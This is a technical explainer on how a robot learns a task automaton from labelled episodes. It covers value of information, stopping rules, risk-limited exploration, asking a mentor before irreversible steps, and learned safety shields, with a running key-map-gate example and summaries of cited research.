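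A wrong correction from the person is more harmful than a wrong answer from the model, because nothing overrides it. Chen and colleagues warn that the person and the language model may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. "Mine only at night", for example, could forbid digging through dirt during the day or apply only to valuable minerals. If both labellers choose the same wrong reading, the learner will have no sign of the error.

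## When a disagreement is worth settling, and when finding out is dangerous

All the scores so far reward information about the task automaton, whether or not it is useful. But a robot usually needs the automaton only to decide what to do, and some disagreements between candidates don't affect that decision. Settling other disagreements may require an episode that the robot cannot undo.

Suppose that success earns a reward of 10 and each item the robot picks up reduces the reward by 1. The episode kmg succeeds under all five candidates, for a total reward of 8. If the candidates are equally likely, mkg succeeds with probability 0.8 and has an average reward of 6, while kg and mg each succeed with probability 0.4 and have an average reward of 3. If the robot had to stop learning now, it would do kmg every time.

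### What a label is worth

The *value of information* of a label is the average improvement it brings to the payoff of the learner's best plan. If U(π) is the expected payoff of plan π, then

VOI(e) = Σ_y P(y | e) max_π U(π | e, y) − max_π U(π).

Information gain counts bits, whereas this formula counts payoff. It gives zero whenever the same plan is best after every possible label.

The label of mkg carries 0.72 bits, yet its value is zero. If the environment rejects mkg, only A2 remains and the best plan is kmg. If the environment accepts it, A1, A3, A4 and A5 remain. Fetching only the key would then succeed half the time and pay 4 on average, so nothing beats the 8 that kmg pays. A robot that carried out mkg for the sake of the label would lose 2 on average and learn nothing it could use. (If the map lay on the way to the key, mkg would be the shorter route and its label would matter.)

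Learning the label of kg can change the robot's plan. With probability 0.4 the environment accepts kg, and the robot can then earn 9 per episode instead of 8, so trying kg raises later rewards by an average of 0.4 per episode. But the attempt itself earns 3 on average instead of 8, and the robot needs 13 further episodes to make up the loss of 5. If each item reduced the reward by 3 instead of 1, the robot would need only three. The information gain is 0.97 bits in both cases.

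If kg fails, mg has a one in three chance of success. Trying mg would lower the expected reward for that episode by 5.67 and raise it by 1/3 for each later episode, so breaking even would take 17 later episodes. A robot with 15 episodes left after trying kg should therefore try kg and, if it fails, return to kmg for the remaining episodes without testing mg.

Valuing labels one at a time can be a mistake. Suppose a person labels kg and is wrong 10% of the time, independently each time. One "accepted" label raises the probability that kg succeeds from 0.4 to 0.86. The average reward for doing kg would then be 7.6, still less than 8, so a single label is worth nothing, and a learner that looks only one label ahead would never request the first. Two "accepted" labels raise the probability to 0.98 and the average reward to 8.8, which makes the pair of labels worth 0.27 per later episode.

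An agent that values information by the reward it expects from it may also stop exploring while it is still unsure. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a case with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent never tries the second action again, even though its belief may be wrong.

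### Predictions, decisions and plans

With reward machines, computing the value of information exactly means solving a separate planning problem for every possible label of every possible episode. Researchers have proposed scores that take less computation but still account for how the learner will use the label.

Bickford Smith and colleagues score an input by how much its label is expected to reveal about the label of another input, drawn at random from those the learner cares about. They call this expected predictive information gain, and use an extreme example to show how it differs from information about the model. A learner wants to know the height of a smooth curve between 0 and 1, but measures it at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information about the whole curve grows without limit, while the information about the stretch between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

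In one of their experiments, choosing questions by ordinary information gain also produced less accurate models as the pool of possible questions grew, because a larger pool contains more obscure inputs. Automaton learners face the same problem, because the pool of event sequences is unlimited and candidates can easily disagree about sequences such as kkkkg that will never matter. In the key-and-map task, mkg yields 0.72 bits, but only 0.17 of them are about whether kg succeeds.

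*Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues, 2021) scores each possible measurement by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about which option is best, such as which treatment a doctor should give a new patient. In an illustration with three options, the measurement selected by this score removed much of that uncertainty, while the one selected by ordinary information gain did not help to choose among them. The method takes a lot of computing time because it retrains its model for every simulated result of every possible measurement.

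The best plan is kmg under candidates A1 and A2, kg under A3, and mg under A4. A5 allows either kg or mg, and the table counts it as favouring kg.

| | kg | mg | mkg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits about the automaton | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Bits about the best plan | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Rise in later payoff per episode | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The decision score is an improvement, but it still gives mkg 0.32 bits, even though a rejection of mkg would only prove that kmg is the best plan, and the robot was going to follow kmg anyway. The labels mg and kg are worth exactly the same, but the score ranks mg lower only because of how we broke the tie in A5. The score measures uncertainty about which plan is best, but not how much better that plan is. A learner should use payoffs when it has enough compute to calculate them.

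### When to stop asking

A learner that needs only a good plan can stop before it has identified the automaton. If the environment accepts kg, then A3 and A5 remain, and kg is a best plan under both. If it rejects kg and then mg, A1 and A2 remain, and kmg is a best plan under both. The robot therefore finds its best plan after 1.6 episodes on average, but needs 2.4 to identify the automaton.

Shehab and colleagues suggest a stopping rule along these lines. Their program currently stops only when all remaining machines are renamed copies of one another, which they think may be too strict. They call two machines *policy-equivalent* if they have the same optimal behaviour after every history, and propose stopping once all candidates are policy-equivalent. They leave the test for this to future work, and it would take extra work because their solver does not infer the machines' rewards.

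Policy equivalence is also stricter than the robot needs. Shehab and colleagues define optimal behaviour so that an agent spreads its choices over equally good actions. Such an agent would sometimes fetch the key and sometimes the map under A5, but would favour the key under A3. A3 and A5 are therefore not policy-equivalent, even though one plan is optimal under both. The robot can use a weaker test, which checks whether a single plan is optimal under every remaining candidate.

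Either way, the learner should keep the remaining candidates. If somebody removes the key from the building, the robot will need to know whether the map alone is enough, and A3 and A5 differ on this.

### Learning from violations

So far we have assumed that a rejected episode only wastes time. In many tasks, though, the labels mean "allowed" and "forbidden", and a rejected episode does damage. If q is the probability that an episode is forbidden, its label carries H(q) bits, which is highest at q = 1/2. A learner that seeks the most informative episodes will therefore choose those with an even chance of being violations.

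Less risky episodes are less informative, but they yield more information per violation. With q = 1%, a label carries 0.08 bits, so the learner needs about 12 such episodes to gain one bit. Those 12 episodes produce 0.12 violations on average, compared with 0.5 for a single evenly split episode, which also yields one bit. The learner can use this approach only if such low-risk episodes exist.

Suppose the designer fits a new lock, and the gate now permanently shuts the robot out if it arrives without the key. This rules out mg, but kg and mkg are still safe to try. Their labels can identify A2, but they cannot separate A1 from A4 or A3 from A5, because the members of each pair differ only on mg. The robot loses nothing by this, because its best safe plan is kmg under both A1 and A4, and kg under both A3 and A5. The robot doesn't need to tell two candidates apart if they differ only on episodes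 it would never carry out, whichever candidate is correct.

Caution does sacrifice some reward when the danger depends on the answer. Suppose instead that the gate shuts the robot out whenever it arrives with the task undone. Now kg is harmless if A3 or A5 is true and disastrous otherwise. With 100 episodes to go, doing kmg every time earns 800. Starting with kg gives a 40% chance of 900 and a 60% chance of losing everything, or about 359 on average. The robot should stay with kmg, even though that means carrying two items forever when one would be enough under three of the five candidates. Knowing the task would add 60 on average, but the risk of finding out by trying outweighs that gain.

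The drawback of caution is clearer when the robot is nearly sure. If A3 and A5 together had a weight of 0.95, starting with kg would have an average payoff of 855, and a robot that refused all possible violations would get 55 less. Whether 7% more payoff justifies a 5% risk of permanent loss is for the robot's owner to decide, and no formula for information can settle it.

### Forbidding risk or charging for it

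The simplest safeguard permits only episodes that no candidate forbids. This works well with the first lock, because the robot already knows what is dangerous and is unsure only about what counts as success. With the second lock it blocks all learning, because whenever the candidates disagree about an episode, at least one of them forbids it. Designers can therefore help a lot by stating the safety rule separately from the task, so that the learner can be certain of the rule while it investigates the task.

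A softer method charges for risk. The learner picks the episode with the highest H(q) − λq, where λ is the price of a violation in bits. Setting the derivative to zero gives the ideal level of risk,

q = 1/(1 + 2^λ).

With no charge this is 1/2, and with a charge of 5 bits it is 1/33, or about 3%. Such a charge makes sense for scratched paint but handles permanent damage poorly, because small risks add up. A robot that ran 100 episodes with a 3% risk each would have less than a 5% chance of finishing them all undamaged. For permanent damage, the learner needs a limit on the total risk over its lifetime.

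### Why trying everything ends badly

Cohen and colleagues prove a general result about what happens without any such limit. It concerns *asymptotically optimal* agents, which eventually do as well as possible from the position they have reached, in every environment a computer could simulate. This requirement is weak, since even an agent in an inescapable trap meets it once it can do no better from there.

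The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for being so limited that it could no longer destroy itself.

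The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely many times.
2. Some other environment matches everything the agent has seen but grants maximal reward forever if the agent tries that course once more.
3. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop trying. It therefore tries everything infinitely often.
4. If one of those things carries at least a probability ε of destruction each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero.

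The theorem does not apply to a robot that considers only A1 to A5, because that robot rules out nearly every environment in advance and stops when its candidates agree. It applies loosely to a learner with no limit on the size of its automata. However many episodes have been tried, some larger automaton fits them all and predicts a reward for an episode the learner hasn't tried. To be safe, a learner has to leave some of those possibilities untested and accept that it may miss something.

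### Asking before the irreversible step

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No method of exploration helps, because the first action permanently fixes the reward. The paper sorts solutions into three groups: assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it prior knowledge, or let it ask for help.

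Asking is well worth it for the robot at the second lock. Only going through the gate is irreversible, so the robot can fetch the key, walk to the gate and ask there whether it may go through. If the answer is no, it goes back for the map. If we ignore the extra walk, asking raises the average reward from 8 to 8.4 even in this first episode, and the robot does not risk being shut out as long as the answer is right.

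A robot that asked for help at every step would be safe but useless. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study whether an agent can ask a mentor what to do less and less often and still avoid catastrophe. At each step some action carries a chance of catastrophe. The agent's score is the product of its chances of surviving each step, so setting a minimum score limits the total risk.

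In general the answer is no. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. If the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks to zero, the agent leaves most sections unexplored and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, but over enough steps the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

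The answer becomes yes under three further conditions. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, that class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, and what is safe in one situation must be nearly safe in similar ones. The agent weights the policies, lowers the weight of those that contradict the mentor, and usually follows a policy drawn at random according to the weights. It asks the mentor occasionally, at random, and whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

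If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 100,000 questions in a million steps for n = 1, about 250,000 for n = 2 and 720,000 for n = 10. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a mentor relying on the guarantee alone would have to remain available for a long time. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible steps and no resets.

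The condition about similar situations is hard to apply to tasks where order matters. The episodes kmg and mkg differ by one swap, yet A2 accepts only the first. For this condition, two histories are similar if they lead to the same state of the true automaton, but the learner is still trying to find out which histories do.

Cohen and colleagues also built an agent, Mentee, that hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. They proved that it hands over control less and less often and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored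 until they fell into traps. It handed over control on about 7% of steps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but it could still walk into a trap while following a plan that it wrongly believed was good.

### Imagined episodes and simulators

A person can judge an episode that nobody carries out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, present a method called ReQueST that invents episodes and asks a user to mark each step as good, neutral or unsafe. They regard the value of information as the ideal score but cannot compute it for large problems, so the program produces four kinds of episode instead:

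- ones on which a committee of reward models disagrees
- ones that the models predict to be very good
- ones that they predict to be very bad
- ones unlike any that the user has already judged.

In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, next to a trap. Using queries about imagined episodes, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any during this stage, and its agent never entered the trap. Two versions were limited to queries about episodes already carried out. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that those versions would rarely get near the trap, and the users were simulated, so the result shows that imagined episodes can help but not how much they usually do.

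ReQueST also needs a model of how the world responds to actions. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on random movements, some of which may be unsafe. They point out that one model can serve many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random data. A learner of automata has an easier job because it can write down "key, gate" and ask whether that sequence would be acceptable.

A simulator lets the robot try dangerous episodes without real damage. It can reveal that the gate shuts the robot out, but only if the simulator's builder included the lock. It contains no information about what the owner wants, so the labels have to come from somewhere else.

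### Shields learned from accidents

A *shield* is a program that blocks actions which, according to a model of the environment, could break a given safety rule. Usually an engineer supplies the model, but Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn it during training by state merging. This lets the shield block actions the agent has never tried, if they resemble ones that went wrong.

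The shield reduced the average number of bad episodes on all seven test problems, with 30 runs each. The number fell by about 77% in a car-racing game, but only by about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a small grid with two robots. In that grid, 73% of test episodes were safe after training with the shield, compared with 80% after training without it, probably because the shield had also blocked useful exploration. Training with the shield took up to two and a half hours longer.

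Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, do the same for environments with chance events and rebuild the shield after every 1,000 episodes. Their agents crossed slippery grids with pits. In one medium-sized grid, shielded agents began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded ones after about twice as many. In another family of grids, the shield made hardly any difference, perhaps because the pits were farther from the best paths.

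Both methods treat an action as safe until an accident provides evidence against it, since a shield that blocked everything unknown would prevent exploration. Early in training, Tappler and colleagues' agents consistently fell into pits in the larger grids, and each fall started a new episode. Waga and colleagues can guarantee safety only once the learned model covers everything the real system can do. A learned shield is therefore useful when the robot can withstand repeated damage, but not when the first mistake is permanent, as with a gate that shuts once.

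### When no candidate predicts the danger

Every safeguard that relies on the committee fails if the true automaton is missing from it. Suppose A2 is true, the second lock is in place, and the committee again contains only the two-state automata A3, A4 and A5, which all accept mkg. The map is closer to the robot than the key, so the robot plans mkg. A rule against episodes that any candidate forbids allows this plan, a penalty for risk is zero, and a shield built from the committee does not block it. A learner that asks for help only when its candidates disagree does not ask. The robot reaches the gate with both items and is permanently locked out.

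Two of the methods above offer a partial defence because they do not wait for a disagreement. The agent of Plaut and colleagues asks about situations unlike those it has already asked about, although their guarantee still requires the right policy to be in the class. ReQueST shows the user the episodes that score highest under its models, so the user can catch a bad one. A robot that did the same would describe mkg to its owner before carrying it out for the first time, and a single "no" would show that all three candidates were wrong.
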